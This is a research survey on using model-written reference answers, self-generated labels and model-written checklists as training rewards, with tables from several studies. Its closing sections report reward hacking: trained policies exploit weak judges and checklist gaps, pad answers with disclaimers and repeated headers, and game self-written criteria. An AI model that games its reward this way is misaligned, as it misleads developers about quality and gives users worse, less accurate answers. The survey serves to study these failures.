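Shi and colleagues used their $40 set of DeepSeek-V3 answers first as examples for the model to imitate and then as a guide for judging the model's own answers. In the second stage, the model wrote five answers to each of the 60,000 prompts and judged every pair itself, making about 600,000 comparisons. The researchers then used the best and worst of each five for preference training.

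The table shows how often two models' answers beat GPT-4's. An older GPT-4 judged the answers on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o judged them on Arena-Hard. ArmoRM is a separately trained reward model.

| Training | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| ArmoRM scores only | 49.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
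| Imitating DeepSeek-V3 | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Imitation, then own judgments without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Imitation, then own judgments with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Imitation, then ArmoRM scores | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

The models judged their own work better when they had a reference answer, a gain of two to six points. With references, they matched or beat the ArmoRM reward model on three of the four comparisons and came within a point of it on the fourth. A developer with good reference answers may therefore not need a separate reward model or the preference data to train one. The references helped most with coding and mathematics. For Qwen, they helped less with creative tasks, where a good answer may look nothing like the reference.

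The choice of model to write the references greatly affected Llama's final score on AlpacaEval but barely changed it on Arena-Hard. With DeepSeek-V3's references, Llama scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval and 58.7 on Arena-Hard. With references from GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, it scored 44.4 and 58.3.

This comparison shows that a small model can improve greatly, as judged by GPT-4, by learning from a stronger one. It did not include human-written answers. Answers from physicians or other experts to the same 60,000 prompts might have worked better or worse, but they would have cost more than $40.

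### When the reference has to be correct

People can still improve references that models write. In a small test by Shi and colleagues, people corrected some of GPT-4o's reference answers. The corrections raised GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 86.8% to 88.4% and GPT-4.1's from 86.7% to 88.6%. Without any reference, the two models had scored 85.4% and 85.3%, so the human edits added at least as much accuracy as the original references had.

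Human corrections matter more on questions the judge can't answer. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers. Each question and its answer took about an hour to write and check. The professionals then graded answers from six models. The researchers also added mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers to those questions, and 15 of the 40 the researchers examined had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

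They measured agreement between judges and human graders with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows GPT-4o's results when it had to choose the correct answer from a pair.

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
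| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

When GPT-4o judged answers using a reference it had written itself, its judgments improved slightly if the reference was right and got worse if it was wrong. A model trained with such a judge would get its least reliable rewards on the questions where it had most to learn. With expert-written references, even Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model, could judge better than GPT-4o did without them.

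The benefit came mostly from the references being correct, and much less from humans having written them. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average agreement with the graders was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct, a difference within the margin of error. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately falsified ones. The comparison may slightly favor the human references, because the graders could see them and, for the finance questions, came from the team that wrote them.

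Krumdick and colleagues conclude that developers should at least have people verify the references, but probably don't need people to write them from scratch. This could save a lot of time on a finance question that takes a professional an hour to write and check, though it still requires someone who would notice mistakes in the references.

### Labels without labelers

Developers can also replace human choices between answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a base model label a dataset by itself, for example by deciding which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels $D$ with a high score

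$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The first term is high if the model can predict each label $y_i$ for an example $x_i$ from all the other labels, which suggests that the labels follow a single idea. The second term, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, is a penalty that counts contradictions, such as labeling reply A better than reply B and also B better than A. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the penalty, the model could make every label predictable by giving all examples the same label.

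The search starts with a few random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and usually keeps a change if it improves the score. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models trained on labels from three sources, measured against each benchmark's own labels.

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
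|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

Only the Alpaca row compares the model with ordinary crowd workers. In that comparison, each human-labelled training example had one person's label, while each test label was the majority view of four people. Training on the model's labels therefore gave better predictions of a group's view than training on single workers' labels. That is a useful result, but pooling several human labels for each training example might have had a similar effect.

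Predictability seems to matter for labels as well as for answers. When the researchers made labels that were as accurate as the model's but had randomly placed errors, models trained on them did worse. Errors that fit the model's understanding of the task apparently do less harm than arbitrary ones.

Wen and colleagues also trained two chat assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained one with a reward model fitted to 5,000 comparisons labeled by the base model, and the other with a reward model fitted to Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were of higher quality. The scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, so they don't measure which assistant users would prefer.

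*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods can work. A large model can fit a small set of human labels exactly and still generalize badly. Favoring labels that are jointly likely under the pretrained model limits this overfitting, because that model has already learned much from human text. For the same reason, the paper calls the full training process semi-supervised, even though the labeling step uses no human labels.

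The method can only find ideas the model already has. To test this, Wen and colleagues imagined a user who likes poems about the sun, and counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun". The model's labels were no more accurate than chance. A few labels from that user would have revealed the preference.

The model may also base its labels on something other than correctness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods on harder datasets. In one, the model had to pick the correct solution to a math problem from two options, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Mentioning the character's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. In another, the model had to decide whether political statements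 were true, but nearly all methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

The methods' confidence was also about as high on political value judgments, which had no correct label, as on arithmetic. Canavan and colleagues used a substitute for internal coherence maximization that takes less compute, and did no fine-tuning, so the original method might handle some of these cases better. This would be hard for developers to check, because they most need such methods where they have no trustworthy labels to compare the results with.

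## Can a model-written checklist replace an expert's?

A checklist is harder to verify than a label because many different checklists could suit the same prompt. HealthBench includes criteria written by physicians, so researchers can train one copy of a model on those criteria and another on model-written ones, then compare the replies. In one such experiment, the model-written checklists worked about as well as the physicians'. But when another team had judges use checklists to choose between two answers, the judges were right far more often with human-written checklists.

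### Training on a model's criteria

Jayalath and colleagues ran the training experiment with the three small models they used to test Compute as Teacher. Each model learned from its own checklists, the physicians' checklists, or a judge that decided without a checklist whether a rollout matched the pseudo-reference. GPT-4o was the judge in both training and testing, as in their main experiment.

| Source of the reward | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
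|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| The model's own checklists | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Physicians' checklists | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Judge without a checklist | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The models' own checklists worked better than the physicians' for Gemma, equally well for Qwen and slightly worse for Llama. Each score has a standard error of about 0.01, so the two-point gap for Llama could easily be chance. The result is more impressive because physicians also wrote the test criteria, so models trained on physicians' checklists had practiced on the same kind of list used to grade them.

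GPT-4o's double role did not directly favor either kind of checklist. But if the models mostly learned what GPT-4o tends to give credit for, almost any sensible checklist would have produced similar gains, and real differences between the checklists would be hard to detect.

Compute as Teacher's scoring may also have weakened the physicians' lists. HealthBench subtracts points for faults, while Compute as Teacher counts the criteria a rollout meets. If the researchers applied that formula to the unchanged lists, a rollout would have gained credit for committing a listed fault.

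The low scores for the judge without a checklist are weak evidence for checklists. That judge, GPT-4o, had instructions to be as strict as possible in deciding whether two answers were equivalent. Strictness suits math problems with numeric answers, but two good replies about blood pressure are rarely equivalent, so the judge may have rejected nearly everything.

### Choosing between two answers

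*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) tested checklists on single decisions. Its benchmark contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets in which people had already marked the better answer. Nine annotators, who were practitioners and doctoral students in computer science or related fields, wrote a checklist for each prompt without seeing the answers. Two people worked independently on each list, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria on which they agreed. Most of the lists have four to six items.

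A judge then chose between the two answers with no checklist, with a checklist it had written from the prompt, or with the human-written one. The table shows how often seven judges picked the better answer.

| Judge | No checklist | Its own checklist | Human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
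| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human checklists than with their own. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained a lot from writing a checklist, but five of the other six judges gained less than five points.

More compute didn't close the gap. GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% when it sampled four checklists per prompt and 46.8% with 32. Having the models revise their checklists changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Yet Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with only two randomly chosen items from the human list, compared with 58.0% with its own full list.

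People also judged less accurately with model-written checklists. Two annotators judged 100 of the pairs and picked the better answer 92% of the time with human checklists, but only 61% of the time with checklists written by a Gemini model. Because they had to follow the list, they may well have recognized the better answer and still marked it down. Zhang and colleagues did not report people's accuracy without a checklist, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from good human lists and how much from bad model ones.

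### Requests with a catch

One user in the benchmark asked for generic Java code to convert queries from SQL, the standard query language for many databases, into queries for MongoDB, which uses a different query language. The code had to "handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. One answer offered a partial converter and claimed it handled everything. The other explained that covering every case wasn't feasible and proposed a converter for a limited set of queries.

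The human checklist required an answer to say that "all cases" was unrealistic, to state which queries it would and wouldn't support, and to provide code for the supported ones. The model's checklist included "all cases" as a literal requirement, and it also required a particular software library and design pattern that the user hadn't mentioned. The honest answer did better on the human checklist, while the misleading one did better on the model's.

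Even this example is less clear than it seems. Elsewhere, when discussing judges' mistakes, Zhang and colleagues describe two answers to the same request. The code in one doesn't compile. The code in the other compiles but leaves the actual conversion as comments, and they count a judge's preference for it as an error. If these are the same two answers, the honest one contained little working code, and they count the same choice as right in one place and wrong in another.

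Another user wrote only "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The question gives no interest rate, and it isn't clear whether 120,000 is a single deposit. One answer asked for the rate, and the other assumed 3% and calculated a result. The human-written checklist required an answer to notice the missing information, ask for it, and avoid calculating a specific figure from guesses. The model-written checklist tested whether the arithmetic was correct under whatever assumptions the answer made. Under that checklist, the answer that assumed 3% passed, and the one that asked for the rate failed because it didn't give a number.

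The guessed rate strongly affects the result. A single deposit of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 in 30 years at 3% a year, and to about 519,000 at 5%. But the human checklist is debatable too. An answer that showed both results and then asked for the real rate would break the rule against guessing, yet many users would probably prefer it to an answer that only asked for the rate.

In both cases, a good answer had to point out a problem with the request. The results by prompt type suggest that model-written checklists are weakest on prompts like these. The table shows accuracy for two of the judges.

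| Type of prompt | Share of pairs | DeepSeek-v3.2: own checklist | DeepSeek-v3.2: human checklist | Gemini 3 Flash: own checklist | Gemini 3 Flash: human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 8.8% | 62.9 | 71.0 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| General chat | 36.5% | 61.3 | 79.7 | 54.4 | 82.1 |
| Science and math | 23.8% | 55.6 | 89.2 | 65.2 | 84.4 |
| Coding | 23.9% | 58.7 | 92.6 | 59.0 | 88.2 |
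| Safety | 7.0% | 31.3 | 95.0 | 25.3 | 91.3 |

When the task was to follow precise instructions, a model could take most of its criteria straight from the prompt, and human checklists raised accuracy by only 8 to 11 points. On safety prompts, they raised it by more than 60 points. For one safety prompt, which asked for graphic detail about a named celebrity's body, the model's checklist required the response to include that detail, while the human checklist required a refusal.

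### Was the comparison fair?

Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that would mislead a judge. They kept a pair if the request was complicated, or if the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, better formatted, or more confident in tone. They also kept pairs on which judge models had made at least two reasoning errors. With no checklist, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 38.8%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The benchmark therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model-written checklist would mislead a judge on ordinary prompts. Selecting cases where models had already failed also disadvantages any method that relies on a model's own interpretation of the prompt.

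The annotators and the models also had different instructions. The annotators' guidelines listed safety as a separate category and asked for criteria covering unstated needs, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The main prompt for the models described them as specialists in following instructions and asked for a checklist to test whether a response "strictly and accurately follows all directives". That wording does little to encourage criteria that reward refusal.

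One badly worded prompt can't explain the whole gap, though. Zhang and colleagues also tried four other methods of writing checklists, and none got above 57% overall or above 39% on safety.

Another measure in the paper makes the models' checklists look worse than they are. It counts a criterion as a "hallucination" if no item on the human list would accept and reject essentially the same answers. By this measure, 72.6% of the criteria from the main method were hallucinations. But the main method's lists averaged about 15 items, and the human lists about five. A model that reproduced all five human criteria and added ten sensible ones would still have a hallucination rate of 67%. A criterion that only one of the two human annotators wrote could also count as a hallucination, because the reviewer kept only what both agreed on.

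In a separate test, another model rated how necessary each criterion was to the user's request. It placed 17.9% of the models' criteria in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements, compared with 10.1% of the human ones. The models did worse, but the problem is much smaller than a rate of 72.6% suggests. Their omissions are probably more serious, because the main method recovered only 47.5% of the human criteria.

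### What the writer of the checklist knows

The models in RubricBench wrote their checklists from the prompt alone. In Compute as Teacher, the model used both the prompt and a pseudo-reference, and Llama did worse without the pseudo-reference.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an expert's answer helps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. In the checklist versions, GPT-4o mini gave each rollout a single rating from 1 to 10 based on the whole checklist, and this rating was the reward.

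| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written checklist, from the question | 32.0 |
| Physicians' checklist | 34.8 |
| Model-written checklist, from the question and a reference answer | 35.9 |

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a model that could read a reference answer wrote checklists as useful as the physicians'. The model's checklists scored 1.1 points higher, but that difference means little, because what looks like the same method scored 37.2 in another of their experiments. When the model wrote checklists without the reference answer, they were hardly better than giving the judge the reference answer directly. The paper says that even its weakest checklist method "significantly surpasses" that approach, but the difference is only 0.3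 points.

Imitating the experts' answers gave the worst result in the table, while turning them into checklists gave the best. The physicians in this experiment could therefore have skipped writing checklists, but someone still had to write good answers to base them on.

Giving the checklist writer a reference answer helped more than using a more capable writer. When six models wrote checklists from the question alone, the trained policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. GPT-4o's checklists led to the highest score, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's did slightly worse than those of its 7-billion-parameter version. With checklists from OpenAI's o3-mini, the trained policy scored 32.4% when o3-mini had no reference answers and 35.9% when it did, a larger gain than switching to any of the other writers would have produced.

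One medical question in the paper is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the problem too fast is risky. The model made the dose of about 150 an essential criterion. A checklist writer that saw only the question could easily have required 780.

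A thin reference answer gives the model writing the checklist much less help. One question in the same paper's science data asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" could affect solubility. That isn't a word, and the question's author probably meant emulsifiers. The reference answer says only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol, so the model had to invent the rest of the checklist. One criterion, weighted 4 out of 5, is that the answer explain how immulcifiers could change solubility. A response that questioned the word could score lower than one that made up an explanation. The savings question had the same fault, but this example is in a training set.

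Gunjal and colleagues also tried one fixed list for all prompts, with items such as whether the response was concise, but it did worse than lists written for each prompt. Training on the prompt-specific lists improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% in relative terms compared with training on a judge's rating alone. Those questions have an answer key, so this gain can't come from learning what a judge rates highly.

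### Borrowing from experts' earlier lists

An expert's checklist for one question can help a model write one for a similar question. Dhole (*RubricRAG*, 2026) had Qwen3-14B write checklists for 300 HealthBench conversations, either from the conversation alone or after reading 20 conversations and the physicians' checklists for them. A small judge model then scored physician-written replies using both the new checklists and the physicians' own.

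| What the checklist writer saw | Rank correlation with scores from physicians' lists | Average score of the replies |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.43 | −0.035 |
| Plus 20 random examples | 0.47 | 0.397 |
| Plus 20 examples from similar conversations | 0.55 | 0.408 |
| (Physicians' own lists) | 1.00 | 0.366 |

When the model wrote checklists without examples, they gave physicians' replies an average score below zero. Dhole describes these lists as too generic, but the one in the paper's main example has a simpler fault: half of its ten criteria subtract points for good behavior. The user is in labor at a small rural health post with no surgery unit and asks what to do if there are complications. One criterion takes five points from a reply that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care".

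The positive points on this list add up to 17 and the negative ones to −17. A reply that meets all ten criteria therefore scores zero, and one that gives the right advice but breaks every safety rule gets full marks. If the model often deducted points for following safety rules, that would explain much of the negative average. Random examples were enough to bring the average close to the physicians', which suggests that the examples mainly taught the model how to use the format.

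Examples from similar conversations also improved the content. By one measure of similarity, the share of physicians' criteria with no close match on the model's list fell from 56% to 41%. For the woman in labor, the model's new list included criteria for practical transport preparations and for advice suited to a place with few resources. The list was also more repetitive. It gave points for recommending a transfer and deducted points for failing to recommend one, so one idea could count twice. One of the twelve new criteria still had the wrong sign.

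The physicians' list for this conversation is also flawed. A reply gains seven points for telling the user that light pressure may help in prolonged labor, and loses ten for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. A reply could easily do both. Correlation with the physicians' scores is therefore an imperfect measure of quality, although it is hard to see what else to use.

### When the writer also sets the trap

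GPT-5.1 had an unusual advantage as a checklist writer in *RUBAS*, by Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), because it had written most of the training tasks itself and didn't have to identify the risks in them. The project trains agents, models that use tools such as web search or file systems, to avoid harmful actions. GPT-5.1 built each task it wrote around a specified risk, added a note on how to evaluate the task, and then wrote a checklist for it.

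The criteria are also easy to check. They specify, for instance, which tools an agent must or must not use, in what order, and with what inputs. A program can check every criterion except whether the agent refused, which a model has to judge.

Loye and colleagues compared checklists from three models with human-revised ones on 200 of the tasks. The human-revised checklists were generally stricter. GPT-5.1's checklists came closest to them, with an average error of 0.115 in the resulting scores. When GPT-5.1 wrote the checklists five times, the scores from its versions differed by 0.120 on the same kind of measure. The human revisions therefore changed the scores about as much as having GPT-5.1 write the checklists again would have.

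Variation between GPT-5.1's attempts may largely cancel out over many tasks, but checklists that are too lenient push training in one direction. People also revised these checklists rather than writing them from scratch. If they started from GPT-5.1's drafts, it isn't surprising that GPT-5.1 came closest.

Training on the model's checklists made agents safer. For Qwen3-8B, the average rate of unsafe behavior on four benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for a simpler reward based on fixed rules. The researchers didn't train an agent on the stricter human-revised lists, so the experiment can't show whether those would have reduced unsafe behavior further.

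### Single verdicts and averages

The strictest check on whether people accept a model's checklists comes from business education. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 615 questions from business school cases. A model turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, and a judge used it to score other models' answers. Three annotators experienced in grading business school work then wrote their own checklists and scored answers before seeing the automatic versions, so the model's checklists could not shape theirs.

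All three annotators graded the same ten answers. They rated every automatic checklist acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of cases they either preferred the automatic score to their own or considered the two equivalent. The automatic scores had only a moderate rank correlation with the human ones (0.54), but the annotators often disagreed with each other too. Three people and ten answers give at most 30 judgments, so the percentages are rough. Every checklist came from an instructor's solution, so the result supports using a model to convert expert knowledge into criteria, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, but doesn't show that a model could do without the solution.

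Patel and colleagues also had three judges score the same three models with these checklists. The judges ranked the models identically overall, but their rankings on individual questions matched only 35% of the time. A scoring method can therefore be unreliable on a single answer but dependable when averaged over hundreds.

Training also benefits from averaging, which helps explain why the results from Compute as Teacher look so much better than those from RubricBench. Suppose that asking about current medication improves a medical reply, but a checklist gives the higher reward to the reply that asks in only 58% of pairs. The checklist is barely better than chance at judging a single pair, but over many pairs independent errors largely cancel out, as they do in majority votes. A policy trained on thousands of prompts can therefore learn a good habit from a rather poor checklist.

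Systematic errors don't average out with more training data. If a model's checklists reward guessing an interest rate whenever the user leaves one out, every additional example of this kind reinforces guessing. The average score over 500 conversations might barely drop as a result if only a few of them contained a missing fact or a false premise.

Developers might therefore get the most from experts by asking them to find prompts where a good response would object, ask a question or refuse, and to write the criteria for those prompts. A model could write the criteria for the rest from a good reference answer. This is a guess based on separate experiments. None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on human-written and model-written checklists for problematic requests, then tested whether the models had learned to notice the problems.

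## How do models exploit model-made targets?

A checklist can work well on ordinary answers and still fail once a policy trains on it, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they scored well. If a judge gives credit for a vague mention of exercise, and that is easier to produce than useful advice, the policy may learn to write vague mentions. Researchers call it reward hacking when the training score rises but the quality that developers wanted to measure does not.

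Policies exploit both mistakes by the judge and gaps in the checklist. A stronger judge prevents most of the undeserved credit, but it can't penalize faults that the checklist leaves out. Human-written checklists also have gaps, though apparently smaller ones.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then rescored the answers with the same checklists. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

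Models had also written the checklists, using a process that *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes. Several frontier models propose criteria based on the prompt and a reference answer, and a model merges their lists. A model then compares two of the best available answers and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional, so that strong models can't easily get full marks. Medical prompts have more than 30 criteria on average.

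With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then leveled off. To measure the undeserved credit, Mahmoud and colleagues checked 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. They looked at criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel models reject:

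$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in R_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in N_t} w_c}$$

Here $N_t$ is the set of criteria newly credited at check $t$ across all the test prompts, $R_t$ is the subset that the whole panel rejects, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. Suppose a reply about blood pressure gains credit for criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the panel rejects only the one with a weight of 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%. A criterion that even one panel model accepts doesn't count as exploited, so the measure is conservative.

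With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The rate also rose by about 25 points for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge.

Variation in a policy's answers may explain part of the rise. Because the answers differ from one check to the next, some criteria are always newly credited, and the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of these once real improvement slows. The panel is also an imperfect reference, since its members matched the experts no better than the strong judge did on a separate set of expert-graded answers.

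The HealthBench results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the panel or the training checklists. GPT-4.1 scored the answers using physicians' criteria. Training with the weak judge raised the policy's score from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, but the score fell to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper puts the loss at a quarter of the gain, but its figures give about a fifth.) With the strong judge in training, the score reached 0.319 and stayed near that level.

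*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise and fall in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. It isn't fully independent of the earlier paper, because the two share a researcher and the RubricHub checklists. GPT-4o mini supplied the rewards and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the results. On ResearchQA, a test of questions about research, the score Claude gave Qwen3-8B peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. By then, every answer on the science prompts ran to the length limit, and the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

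### How judges go wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had models describe and sort 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that the whole panel rejected. Nearly all fell into three groups of similar size. In the blood pressure case, they might look like this:

- The judge accepts part of a compound criterion (36.0% of cases). The checklist requires the reply to recommend less salt and explain why. The reply recommends less salt without explaining, and the judge gives full credit.
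- The judge treats something implied as if the reply had stated it (34.6%). The checklist requires advice to see a doctor. The reply mentions that doctors often prescribe tablets, and the judge infers the advice.
- The judge matches the topic and misses the specific claim (29.4%). The checklist requires a warning that very high readings with chest pain need emergency care. The reply says that high blood pressure can be dangerous, and the judge accepts this.

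The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might therefore prevent up to a third of the errors, whichever judge a developer uses.

Policies exploit some of a judge's biases much sooner than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge by giving answers with a chosen feature a bonus of 0.5. On instruction-following prompts, the policy began to exploit a bias toward certain words at about step 116, but one toward self-praise only at about step 478. Early in training, the favored words were slightly more common in good answers than in poor ones, whereas the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones.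 When a feature tends to accompany good answers, training rewards both together, so the policy produces the feature more often and starts to exploit the bonus sooner. By this reasoning, a bias toward long, thorough answers should be among the first that a policy exploits.

### Higher scores for worse answers

Even with the strong judge, training seems to have made the medical answers worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklists, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the checklists, on a scale from 1 to 7.

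| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the checklists mainly rewarded adding content. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

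This can happen even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a checklist for the patient with high blood pressure has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine each require the reply to mention a particular topic, such as salt, exercise, alcohol or potassium, and the tenth requires it to contain no false medical claims. A short, accurate reply covers five topics and scores 6/10. A long reply covers all nine but says that everyone with high blood pressure should take potassium supplements, which can be dangerous for people with kidney disease. It fails the tenth criterion but still scores 9/10. The short reply would win only if the accuracy criterion had more weight than four of the other criteria combined.

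It's easy to list the facts an answer should include, but nobody can list every way it might mislead. RubricBench showed that models also miss many criteria that people would include.

When judging without a checklist, the panel was instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score an answer with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, accurate one. This standard is sensible, but the comparison is weaker because it favors the original model and no people compared the answers. The fall in factual correctness seems to come mainly from the trained model saying more. As answers met more inclusion criteria, they tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed.

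### Criteria a model writes for itself

If a policy is rewarded for meeting criteria it wrote, training favors easy criteria. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes a checklist and then an answer, and half of its reward depends on whether the answer meets the checklist. For the blood pressure question, the policy could write a single criterion, "mentions blood pressure", and earn that half of the reward every time.

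To prevent this, the researchers added a reward for writing about ten criteria:

$$R_{\text{fmt}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|n - 10|}{5}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of criteria. Ten criteria earn 1, eight earn 0.6, and five or fewer earn nothing. This formula discourages short lists but not trivial ones, since ten empty criteria would also earn full marks. The better protection is probably another part of the reward, which checks the answer against an existing checklist that the policy can't change. Yu and colleagues found no sign of a collapse. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 3.87 points more on instruction-following tests than one trained only on the existing checklists.

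A good criterion can also become useless as the policy improves, because it has no effect on training once every rollout meets it. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) filter out such criteria in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, where a policy writes criteria for its own mathematical reasoning. They keep a criterion only if some rollouts meet it and others don't, and meeting it correlates with a correct final answer at more than 0.2.

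Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct. If three correct rollouts and one incorrect rollout meet a criterion, the correlation between meeting it and being correct is 0.5, and the criterion is kept. If two correct and two incorrect rollouts meet it, the correlation is zero and the criterion is dropped. The policy also earns a reward for the share of its criteria that pass this test, which encourages it to write new ones as the old ones stop distinguishing answers. But the test needs a known correct answer, so it wouldn't work for the patient's question.

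### When the majority is wrong

Training on majority votes needs no judge or checklist, but a policy can still reinforce its own mistakes. If the most frequent answer is wrong, training makes it more frequent, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop. Wang and colleagues showed in their analysis of majority votes that more rollouts can't break it. *Tool Verification* instead checks answers with tools and gives verified ones more weight in the vote.

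A narrow win can also have a surprisingly strong effect. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) derives the advantage that Group Relative Policy Optimization gives each rollout with the winning answer:

$$\hat{A}^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

where $f$ is the share of rollouts that gave that answer. If six of eight rollouts agree, each gets an advantage of 0.58. If only two agree and the rest are scattered, each gets 1.73, so training pushes each of them three times as hard toward the less reliable label. The paper therefore gives no positive reward unless one answer clearly leads.

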